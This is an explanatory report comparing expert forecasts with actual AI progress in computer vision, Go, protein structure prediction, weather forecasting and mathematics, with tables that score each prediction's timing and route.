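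Many of the researchers who switched to neural networks were already established in computer vision. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman were on the Oxford team that described its method as a conventional pipeline in 2012. Two years later they entered convolutional networks with up to 19 layers, cut their error rate to 7.3 per cent and won the task of locating an object within a picture.

Vision researchers questioned and tested the method before they switched to it. Malik attended the workshop where the Toronto team presented its results, and he remembers that the audience was impressed but asked hard questions. They wanted to know whether the method could also find several objects in one scene, and whether other groups could reproduce it or it was fragile. He and his Berkeley colleagues, among them Ross Girshick, then adapted the network to detect objects, and did so better than anyone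 before them on the vision field's own benchmark. In the ImageNet contest, the best detection score rose from 22.6 out of 100 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. Malik changed his mind after seeing the kind of evidence he had said in advance would persuade him.

In 2012 the Toronto team predicted that waiting for faster chips and larger datasets would be enough to improve their results. By 2015 the error of the best networks had fallen by another factor of three, though the contest's training set had not grown and new designs with more layers contributed a good deal. The team also expected a gain from first training a network on unlabelled pictures. The winners of the next two contests did not need this step. Hinton had been right about neural networks when most of the vision field was wrong, but he later misjudged how soon they would replace radiologists.

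### Why chess methods failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and avoid capture. As in chess, both players can see the whole board and there are no dice, so a computer can in principle work out the best move by looking ahead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, this way in May 1997. A chess program follows its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula that, at its simplest, adds up the pieces, counting a pawn as one point, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Then it chooses the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies.

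A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead means considering 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions in chess and 250⁴, or 3.9 billion, in Go. Faster computers could have made up part of that difference, but nobody could write a formula for scoring Go positions. The stones are all alike, and a group's value depends on whether it will survive, which the players may not settle for another fifty moves.

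When Deep Blue won, the best Go programs could not challenge a decent amateur, according to *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can’t Win* (Levinovitz, 2014), an article in *Wired*. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, normally nine at most. At the US Go Congress in August 1998, the program Many Faces of Go received 29 stones and still lost, in a game that *Two Representative Computer Go Games* analyses move by move.

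The most quoted Go forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who enjoyed the game. In July 1997 he told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Hut had no special knowledge of Go programs, so his forecast is weak evidence of what specialists believed, although people often cite it as their view.

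David Fotland, a specialist who wrote Many Faces of Go, gave the same newspaper no date. He said that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program had to play smart like a person. He still held this view in 2002, when Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* reported him saying that writing a strong Go program would teach more about making computers think like people than writing a strong chess program. He was right that Deep Blue's method would not carry over to Go, but the next big advance came from a kind of search that used almost no knowledge of how people play.

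### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom found a way to do without the scoring formula. His program, Crazy Stone, evaluated a position by playing the game out to the end many times with mostly random moves and counting the wins. A player with secure territory tends to win even when both sides blunder, so the share of wins is a rough guide to who is ahead. The physicist Bernd Brügmann had tried random games in 1993, but Coulom's program also kept a growing tree of the moves it had tried and used the results to decide which moves to explore further. He called this Monte Carlo tree search.

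The program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves that it has hardly tried. In a widely used rule, published the same year by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, it next explores the move with the highest value of

wins/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where *n* is the number of games played out from that move, *N* is the number from all moves together, and *c* sets how adventurous the program is. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that the program has played 100 games. Move A has won 36 of 60, move B 15 of 30, and move C 4 of 10. Their values are 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88, 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89, and 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If C goes on losing, the second term shrinks and the program returns to B and A. After many thousands of games, the tree is deep along the promising lines and shallow elsewhere,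 so the program never has to examine all 3.9 billion positions.

Go programs improved fast, and American Go E-Journal (2014) credits the method with the latest breakthroughs. According to the MetaFilter post *the machinery that was built up for computer chess is pretty useless*, Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, with a four-stone handicap in March 2013, and Ishida called the program a "genius". Without a handicap, it was still weaker than the best amateurs. In 2014 it lost a match to the German amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut, though it won the first game.

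### The ten-year forecasts

In 2014, Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap. Coulom, who was as well qualified as anyone to answer, said, "I think maybe ten years," but added that he did not like to make predictions. His estimate implied 2024, but a machine won such a game in October 2015.

He gave no probability, but if "maybe ten years" meant an even chance of success by 2024, and the chance was the same every year, the probability of success within seventeen months was about 9 per cent. A good forecaster would be that surprised about once in eleven tries, so his answer alone doesn't show poor judgement. Programs needed more than 29 stones against a strong amateur in 1998 and four against a professional in 2013, and a straight line through those two handicaps reaches zero in 2015. That line deserves little trust because it is based on two games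 against different opponents, but it would have suggested that ten years was too long an estimate.

In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had also predicted that a machine would beat the best Go players in about ten years. He thought Deep Blue's intensive search, which Fotland had called worthless, would be enough. A machine did beat one of the best players in 2016, but it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had and relied on learned judgement, which Hsu had not expected to need.

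### AlphaGo

The machine was AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. It treated the Go board as a 19-by-19-pixel image and gave it to convolutional networks. Its designers trained one network on positions from strong amateurs' games to predict the next move, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. With a network to predict moves, the search could concentrate on a handful of likely ones. Considering ten moves at each turn instead of 250 reduces the number of positions four moves ahead from 3.9 billion to 10,000. The designers trained a second network to estimate, from the position alone, who would win, which nobody had been able to write a scoring formula to do. Monte Carlo tree search combined the two networks, and averaged the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end.

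AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in a private match in London. DeepMind announced the result the following January, when Scientific American reported it.

Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, agreed to play AlphaGo in March 2016. In February he told reporters that he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He could study the program's games against Fan Hui, a much weaker professional, and judged correctly that the version in those games was no match for him. But DeepMind had kept training it for five months. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and in October DeepMind presented a version that had learned only by playing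 against itself, which took it further from Fotland's advice than any earlier version.

Lee's specific forecast failed within weeks. His expertise was in playing Go, so he could judge a program's past games better than its programmers could, but he had no way of knowing how fast it was improving.

### How far outside were the methods?

Neural networks were not new to computer vision. LeCun (2010) lists earlier applications of convolutional networks, including face detection from 1994, handwriting recognition from 1998, and a 2004 paper on object recognition at the vision field's leading conference. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher who disputes the usual division of credit, points out in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that others had run neural networks on graphics chips as early as 2004. He also cites a network that set a record on handwritten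 digits in 2010 using decades-old backpropagation, which suggested that hardware mattered more than new algorithms.

The winning method in 2012 came from a neighbouring field, machine learning, where a minority had kept working on it. Vision researchers supplied the pictures and the contest. The hardware came from the most distant source, the chip company Nvidia, which had developed it to draw video games. A vision specialist could have known about all of these by 2010, though few people in any field had combined them.

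The line between insiders and outsiders is even harder to draw in Go. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go. Aja Huang, who placed the machine's stones on the board in the match against Lee, had written a champion Go program as a doctoral student under Coulom. Sutskever, of the winning Toronto team, also co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. In December 2014, seven months after Coulom's forecast, Huang, Silver, Sutskever and a colleague reported that a convolutional network could beat an established Go program in 97 per cent of games without any search. In AlphaGo, which grew out of that work, computer Go researchers combined their own search method with an outside method that had won in vision in 2012.

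Coulom's "ten years" was probably a fair estimate for tree search with random games, but it left out neural networks. By the end of 2014, another specialist in the same small field could have corrected it. Vision researchers did better at correcting themselves once they saw the results, but The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complains that, under the new consensus, work without neural networks has become difficult to publish.

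Most of the evidence from these two fields consists of remarks to reporters and recollections, which are weaker than surveys that ask hundreds of AI researchers when they expect AI to reach particular milestones.

| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Perhaps a hundred years or more until a computer beats humans at Go | Timing error of more than 80 years: it took about 18; not a specialist |
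| July 1997 | David Fotland | Brute-force search is worthless for Go; a program must play like a person | Right about chess-style search; random games and later self-play succeeded without human-like play as a model |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | A program will match the best Go players within ten years, by intensive search | Right on timing; route error |
| May 2008 | Yann LeCun | Nobody can build higher-level image features by hand; networks must learn them | Right on route; no date |
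| Before October 2012 | Most vision researchers, by later accounts | Neural networks will not compete with hand-designed features | Route error, with no date: 15.3 per cent error against 26.2 |
| 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton | Faster chips and more data will improve the results | Right: error fell by a further factor of three by 2015, with help from new designs |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Maybe ten years until a program wins without a handicap | Timing error of more than eight years: it took 17 months |
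| February 2016 | Lee Sedol | He will beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 | Wrong: he lost 4–1 |

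## What did protein and weather scientists expect of machine learning?

Protein and weather scientists put more of their expectations in writing than vision and Go specialists did. In December 2018 a biologist who worked on protein structure published a forecast with a date and a score. In February 2021 a group of weather researchers published their reasons for thinking neural networks could not yet replace the established forecasting system. The biologist and the weather researchers were already using neural networks themselves. In each case, other researchers went further than they had expected within two years.

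### The protein contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. In the cell the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from a gene. Finding the shape is harder. It usually means growing a crystal of the protein and working out where the atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. The prediction problem is to calculate the shape from the order of the amino acids.

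Since 1994 researchers have compared their methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers obtain protein shapes that laboratories have not yet published and give the entrants only the amino-acid sequences, so nobody can tune a program to the answers. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one, find the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. If 40 per cent are within 1 ångström, 70 within 2, 90 within 4 and all within 8, the score is (40 + 70 + 90 + 100) ÷ 4 = 75.

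According to Mohammed AlQuraishi's blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), random guesses score about 20, a roughly correct shape scores 50, and an accurate overall shape scores 70. Above 90, the small details are also correct.

### How AlphaFold used evolution

For about ten years before the 2012 contest, the best scores for the hardest proteins, those unlike any whose shape was known, barely rose. Progress resumed when academic groups learned to use evidence from evolution. Many species have their own version of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a change in one often harms the protein unless the other changes too. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge in half the species and position 75 has a negative charge in half. If the positions varied independently, about 25 per cent of species would have both. If 45 per cent do, the two have probably changed together,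 and so probably lie close together in the folded shape.

From about 2011, several groups used this to predict which pairs of amino acids lay within 8 ångströms of each other, and then searched for a protein shape that fitted the predictions. In 2016, before DeepMind entered the field, Jinbo Xu's group added a deep convolutional network to improve the predicted pairs. AlQuraishi thinks this was the closest his field came to an equivalent of the 2012 ImageNet contest.

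DeepMind, the maker of AlphaGo, first entered CASP in 2018 with a program called AlphaFold. Its network predicted distances between pairs of amino acids, as Senior, Evans and colleagues, in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, describe. For each pair it gave a probability to every possible distance. The program then looked for the shape with the smallest total of

−log P₁₂(d₁₂) − log P₁₃(d₁₃) − log P₂₃(d₂₃) − …

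with one term for every pair. Here d₁₂ is the distance between amino acids 1 and 2 in the candidate shape, and P₁₂ is the probability that the network gives to that distance. If the network gives 60 per cent to a distance of about 7 ångströms and 5 per cent to about 13, a shape with the pair 7 apart adds 0.5 to the total, and a shape with them 13 apart adds 3.0. Starting from a rough shape, the program moved the chain step by step in the direction that lowered the total. It also corrected for distances that are common in all proteins and added a more traditional formula from physics.

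### What AlQuraishi expected

AlQuraishi was then a systems biology fellow at Harvard. In a 2019 interview with Software Engineering Daily, *Protein Deep Learning*, he described himself as a computational biologist who used machine learning. He had entered the 2018 contest with his own neural network, which did poorly.

AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, called DeepMind's result roughly "two CASPs in one", because the best score had risen by about 1.8 times the recent gain per contest. He pointed out that academic groups had made an equally large advance between 2014 and 2016, which drew few headlines. If the trend continued, he wrote, predicting a protein's overall shape could perhaps count as solved in four years, with an average score of about 85. He saw no real reason to believe that it would continue without new ideas, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event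 and the gain from its excellent engineering might not be repeated.

In late 2020, when AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its new program, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of about 80. The median was 92.4. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while the first AlphaFold had been best for about a third. According to the International Union of Crystallography's page *DeepMind and CASP14*, its predictions for about two-thirds of the targets scored above 90, where the differences between prediction and experiment are about the size of experimental error.

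The figures for 2016 and 2018 come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* by the pseudonymous blogger automatic-ally (2018), who worked from AlQuraishi's post. They are averages for the hardest proteins, whereas the 2020 figure is a median for all the proteins, so the table somewhat exaggerates the last jump.

| Contest | Best score | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2002–2012 | Almost flat | Little |
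| 2014 | Slightly higher | First use of evolutionary pairs |
| 2016 | About 40 | Better use of evolutionary pairs |
| 2018 | About 58 | AlphaFold |
| 2020 | 92.4 | AlphaFold 2 |

The date in AlQuraishi's published forecast was about two years too late. He also admitted to an unpublished forecast from 2018, when he did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s and might have said that reaching them would require simulating the physics of the atoms. This is a recollection, but he had little reason to invent it, because it makes him look worse.

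AlQuraishi predicted his academic colleagues' progress well. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and he judged that the second-best group in 2020 was about on course for that. But AlphaFold 2's typical error was already 1.6 ångströms. Like Lee Sedol before his match with AlphaGo, AlQuraishi could assess the existing program but not how fast DeepMind was improving it.

### Why the academics did not get there first

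In 2018 AlQuraishi called the result "a serious indictment of academic science". Dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, had lost to about ten people at DeepMind. He partly blamed the contest, because groups kept their methods secret until the results came out and so learned from one another only once every two years. He thought that Xu's group and Yang Zhang's, which came second, together had known enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. Universities also employed hardly any professional software engineers.

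Most of the field had also assumed that predicted pairs had to go into an elaborate folding program. AlQuraishi's own network had met resistance because it skipped that step. DeepMind's team assumed this too at first, and found only halfway through the contest that the simple search was enough.

In his 2020 post he gave most of the credit to the particular people at DeepMind, but he also blamed the way universities organise research. Students and junior researchers leave after a few years and need individual credit, whereas DeepMind's professionals stayed, and its summary of AlphaFold 2 had 18 joint first authors.

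One insider wrote these explanations within days of a defeat. They may well explain why no university built AlphaFold 2, but they do not explain his forecast. He already knew in 2018 that his field was slow and DeepMind was fast, but he underestimated how much further DeepMind could get with a new design.

The first AlphaFold, like the academic programs, reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions before the network used them. AlphaFold 2 kept the sequences themselves and went through them repeatedly, using its current estimate of the shape to determine which ones got the most weight. DeepMind also trained the whole system at once, from the sequences to the final positions of the atoms. AlQuraishi and another group had each published a network trained this way, though neither could compete with the best programs.

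In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of single protein chains, and it needed related sequences to do it. It could not yet predict how several proteins fit together or handle proteins that contain metals, and it was not precise enough for much of drug design. AlQuraishi thought most of these problems were now a matter of engineering, except for understanding how a chain folds, which he said might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

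### Forecasting the weather from equations

To forecast the weather from physical equations, meteorologists first need to know the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites make millions of measurements a day but leave large gaps. Meteorologists fill these by combining the measurements with an earlier short forecast, which is called data assimilation. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models. It uses the conservation of momentum, mass and energy to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches day ten. For clouds and other things smaller than a box, modellers use approximate formulas that they tune by experience.

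The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with the leading global weather model, had steadily improved its simulation-based forecasts for decades. Protein scientists had no comparably successful simulation to defend.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network *f*:

next state = current state + f(current state, previous state)

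GraphCast, a later model from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead and uses each prediction as an input to the next step, so forty steps make a ten-day forecast. The network learns from ERA5, a public archive in which ECMWF has reconstructed the world's weather since 1940 by combining past measurements with its own physical model. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's predictions as close as possible to the archive, first for a single six-hour step and then over several steps in a row.

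### Schultz's reasons, and the models that followed

In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany asked whether neural networks could replace every step of weather forecasting, from processing raw measurements to producing the forecast. They thought it "not inconceivable", but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. They wanted the method to succeed, and complained that other researchers had dismissed powerful networks on the basis of poor results from very simple ones.

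Many of their colleagues had smaller ambitions. *Towards implementing artificial intelligence post-processing in weather and climate* (2021), which came out of a 2019 workshop in Oxford, concerns neural networks that correct the output of physical models. Others were already trying to replace the models. In an October 2021 talk, *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?*, Durran (2021) presented a learned model of six atmospheric variables. In April 2022, Durran, Weyn and colleagues (2022) no longer phrased the title as a question when they gave a seminar for the US government's modelling centre, *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction*. NWP is numerical weather prediction, the physics-based method.

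Between the two talks, in February 2022, Ryan Keisler published *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, which describes a model he built alone. He trained it in five and a half days on one graphics processor, for about $370. On the weather of 2020, it generally did better than the US government's global model and somewhat worse than ECMWF's. The comparison was not quite fair to the physical models, because Keisler made his forecasts afterwards, from ERA5 data that could include measurements taken up to 12 hours after a forecast's start time. He tried to correct for this by shifting his scores by six hours.

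Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, followed in November 2022. ECMWF staff ran it on their computers, starting from the same data as their own forecast. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) reports that for forecasts three or more days ahead, Pangu-Weather's average error was as low as the operational model's.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, December 2022) compared the model of the same name with ECMWF's best single forecast on 1,380 targets: 69 quantities, such as temperature or wind at a given height, at 20 times up to ten days ahead. The model was more accurate on 90 per cent of them. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, high above the weather people notice. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one processor, while ECMWF's physical model needed about an hour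 on a supercomputer.

Schultz and colleagues had given four main reasons for doubt, which these models allow one to check.

Weather data are awkward for neural networks. Temperature and rainfall follow different statistical patterns, some processes last minutes and others months, and the links between variables change with the time of day. Schultz and colleagues knew of remedies for many of these problems but of no network that handled all of them at once. Keisler needed few such remedies. He used a kind of network that had already worked for simulating other physical systems. He gave it 78 numbers for each place on the globe, whereas the best earlier networks had predicted fewer than five.

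Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting*, count at least seven groups that claimed to beat ECMWF's single forecast from early 2022 on. They credit new network designs as well as the computers and specialists of large technology companies. One could call this the fundamental breakthrough that Schultz and colleagues were waiting for, but both of the main designs, graph networks and transformers, existed before February 2021. Schultz and colleagues neither defined "fundamental breakthrough" nor gave a date for it, so nobody can judge whether their expectation was met.

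A neural network can learn patterns that violate conservation laws, and Schultz and colleagues thought it would probably need some built-in physical constraints or specially prepared data to succeed. Keisler imposed no conservation laws on his network and was surprised that its forecasts stayed stable for about six days before hexagonal patterns began to appear. GraphCast also had no such laws built in, and it beat the physical model over ten days. Both networks, however, had learned from an archive that a physical model had helped to make.

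Physical constraints do help with longer simulations. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024) describes a hybrid that keeps a solver for the large-scale equations and learns the rest. It matched the best physics-based and purely learned models for weather. It could also simulate the climate over decades, which purely learned models had not been shown to be stable enough to do.

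Schultz and colleagues were concerned that extreme weather would be too rare for neural networks to learn from. They calculated that a network learning to predict more than 25 millimetres of rain in an hour in Germany would have fewer than ten examples for any one place in a decade. The concern was justified, but more for some extremes than others. GraphCast predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's model from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. It also predicted extreme heat better at five and ten days ahead, but not at 12 hours. Pangu-Weather predicted the strength of cyclones poorly.

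The training method makes the problem worse. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 100 kilometres an hour or to miss it and leave winds of 20. A forecast of 60 has an average squared error of 40², or 1,600. A forecast of 100 has half of 80², or 3,200. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours 60, which will be wrong in either case, and produces maps that are too smooth. Lam and colleagues tested whether this effect explained GraphCast's better results by also blurring the physical forecast in the way that most improved its score. GraphCast still did better on 88 per cent of the targets.

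Weather services estimate a forecast's uncertainty by running a physical model dozens of times from slightly different starting points and seeing how far the results spread. Schultz and colleagues wrote that much remained to be done before neural networks could estimate uncertainty equally well. Almost two years later, Lam and colleagues still named uncertainty as a key limitation of GraphCast. By 2024 the hybrid model was competitive with ECMWF's multiple forecasts from one to fifteen days ahead.

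Schultz and colleagues were also clearly wrong about the route deep learning would take. They argued that it was better suited to replacing the whole forecasting chain than the physical model alone, because a network could go straight from measurements to whatever the user wanted to know. Keisler, Huawei and DeepMind instead replaced only the model and left data assimilation to the physicists. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025) later presented a system for the whole chain.

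### In daily use by 2026

By early 2024 ECMWF was running several of the outside models every day as an experiment and publishing the forecasts. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, who work at ECMWF and at German, Swiss and Norwegian institutes, report in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) that learned models now run operationally as public services and often give better forecasts several days ahead. Dueben and Bauer had published one of the first global learned forecasts in 2018.

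Dueben and colleagues also note that the learned models predict fewer quantities than physical models, at coarser steps in space and time, and that most still need a physical model for their training data and starting conditions. This ties their progress to the slower progress of physical models, and their scores are now improving more slowly than they did at first.

### Data that the insiders had built

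In both fields the successful method depended on data that specialists had spent decades collecting. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein shapes measured in laboratories, and from the collected sequences of related proteins. The machine-learning weather models learned from ERA5, a record of past weather. A physical weather model had filled in much of that record, so the new models learned partly from the output of the specialists' old method.

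Protein scientists also had an agreed score and a blind contest, which left little room to dispute the result. Later claims that AI had discovered new materials were easier to dispute. In weather research, Schultz and colleagues complained that ready-made test sets were largely missing, and named WeatherBench, from 2020, as an exception. Keisler took the scores of earlier learned models from WeatherBench.

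Forecasters in either field could have checked whether it had a large public archive and a score that outsiders could understand. By 2021 both fields had these. AlQuraishi drew this lesson in 2020, when he advised academics that DeepMind would probably next attack problems with clear goals, agreed measures and plenty of data. His 2018 forecast had also included a year and a score, so anyone could see two years later how far off he had been.

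| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | AlQuraishi | Overall protein shapes perhaps solved in four years, with an average score of about 85, if the trend continues | Timing error of about two years: median of 92.4 in 2020 |
| 2018, recalled in December 2020 | AlQuraishi | Scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s, perhaps only with simulated physics | Timing error of more than five years, and a route error, if he remembered correctly |
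| February 2021 | Schultz and colleagues | Fundamental breakthroughs needed before networks can replace the whole forecasting chain | Too vague to score; learned models rivalled the best physical model within two years, but most still needed physics-based starting data in 2026 |
| February 2021 | Schultz and colleagues | Replacing the whole chain suits deep learning better than replacing the physical model alone | Route error: the model alone came first |
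| February 2021 | Schultz and colleagues | Success likely only with some built-in physical constraints or specially prepared data | Largely wrong for forecasts up to ten days; constraints helped with climate |
| December 2022 | Lam and colleagues | Learned models will complement traditional forecasting and should not count as a replacement for it | Right as of June 2026 |

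## What did mathematicians expect of AI?

A proof either follows from the accepted rules or it doesn't, so mathematicians could check a machine's answers without an archive like the Protein Data Bank. From 2023, several said publicly how far they expected AI to get, and some gave dates or odds. Most thought AI would not solve the famous open problems for years. In September 2026 an AI system solved one of these problems, and in November a number theorist and an AI model solved the best known of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

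### Forecasts up to the spring of 2025

Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, holds a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. In June 2023, he predicted in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023) that "2026-level AI" would be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research if people used it properly and connected it to internet search, algebra software and programs that check proofs. The models available at the time produced mathematics that sounded expert but often turned out to be nonsense when he read it line by line.

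In late 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interviewed the Fields medallists Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, and Evan Chen, an expert on mathematical contests. All four thought that AI could in principle take over mathematical research. Borcherds said it would almost certainly overtake people within a hundred years, but not in the next year, and guessed "about ten years or so." Tao thought AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three to four years, because mathematicians would first need long experience of working alongside it. He said full automation might be possible within a decade if somebody paid for the equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

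Tao was doubtful mainly because AI models learned little from their own failures. Mathematicians publish their best proofs and throw away the failed attempts, so a model trained on their papers has no examples of how researchers recover from bad ideas. He added that in some specialities, only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas.

Epoch AI had just built a benchmark, FrontierMath, for which more than 60 mathematicians wrote extremely hard problems. Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest of them for at least several years.

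Not everyone was so calm. At the Joint Mathematics Meeting in Seattle in January 2025, the mathematician Lev Reyzin showed a slide that read "Proofs are amenable to chess techniques" and "Our Days are Numbered". *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reproduced the slide. It gave no date, but the comparison had a sound basis, because proofs, like chess, have fixed rules, so a computer can try many moves and check for itself whether it has succeeded.

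In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. He wins if the best models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The models must work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing for each paper. Litt is also the judge, which is an odd arrangement. He risks $3 to win $1, which implies that he thought AI had at most about a 25 per cent chance of succeeding. Few forecasts by specialists in any field include a deadline, a price limit and a probability, as this bet does.

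### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. Over the next 25 years mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. People discussing how far AI could go in mathematics often used the other six as the test.

In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within "a year or year and a half". But in June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them.

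The following month, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, and the median forecasts in a 2022 tournament had put an Olympiad gold medal in 2030 or later. That July, Litt asked whether the result put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis "clearly on the horizon" and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Models had trouble with long tasks and long-term planning, and lacked training data, though he said researchers might solve some or all of these problems soon.

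Litt's remark contains no date, and it was literally true, since no proof was clearly on the horizon in July 2025. But a proof came sixteen months later, and a reader who took "obviously not" to mean "not for a long time" would have been badly misled.

The most systematic forecast came that autumn from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly predictions. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made by 277 of them, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts' median forecast of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

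The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For 2030, a quarter of them put the chance at 50 per cent or more and another quarter at 10 per cent or less. For 2040, the most confident tenth said 95 per cent or more, while the least confident tenth said 10 per cent or less. The disagreement was between individuals; as groups, computer scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public all gave much the same answers.

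Many of the doubters reasoned from the record of one Millennium problem solved in 25 years. That rate, 4 per cent a year, implies about a 9 per cent chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and 19 per cent by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecasts for AI were almost identical, at 10 and 20 per cent. In effect, the panel expected AI to contribute to Millennium problems at about the rate at which mathematicians had been solving them without it. The panel expected a noticeable speed-up only in its forecast for 2040, for which the record alone gives 46 per cent.

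Some low forecasts may have had more to do with the prize rules than with mathematics. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in print before it awards a prize, and several panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do.

Around the end of 2025 Litt told Epoch AI that he expected AI to solve no Millennium problem on its own within ten years, and people and machines together to solve none or one. He put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in that time at about 15 per cent, and said that AI had hardly changed his estimate. He explained that models could apply known techniques reliably, but he had not seen one make an interesting new definition, ask a fruitful question or build a theory. When he asked them for ideas about deep open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. He added that a person can "make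 friends with" a new mathematical object by working through examples for months, whereas a model could learn a new subject thoroughly only if its makers retrained it.

In the same conversation, one of his interviewers extended the trend in FrontierMath scores and guessed that AI would probably saturate the benchmark by the end of the following year. Litt thought a saturated benchmark would be weak evidence of AI's ability to do research.

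### From FrontierMath to Navier–Stokes

The interviewer was right about the benchmark. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and the best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. The LEAP panellists knew that scores were still under 10 per cent that autumn. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, solving the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before. Tao had expected the benchmark to resist AI for "several years at least", but it did so for less than two years.

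In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave AI models a week to answer ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The same month, Litt announced that he expected to lose his bet, which he had made within the previous eleven months and which still had four years to run. He thought he had misjudged existing models, "let alone near-future models", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*.

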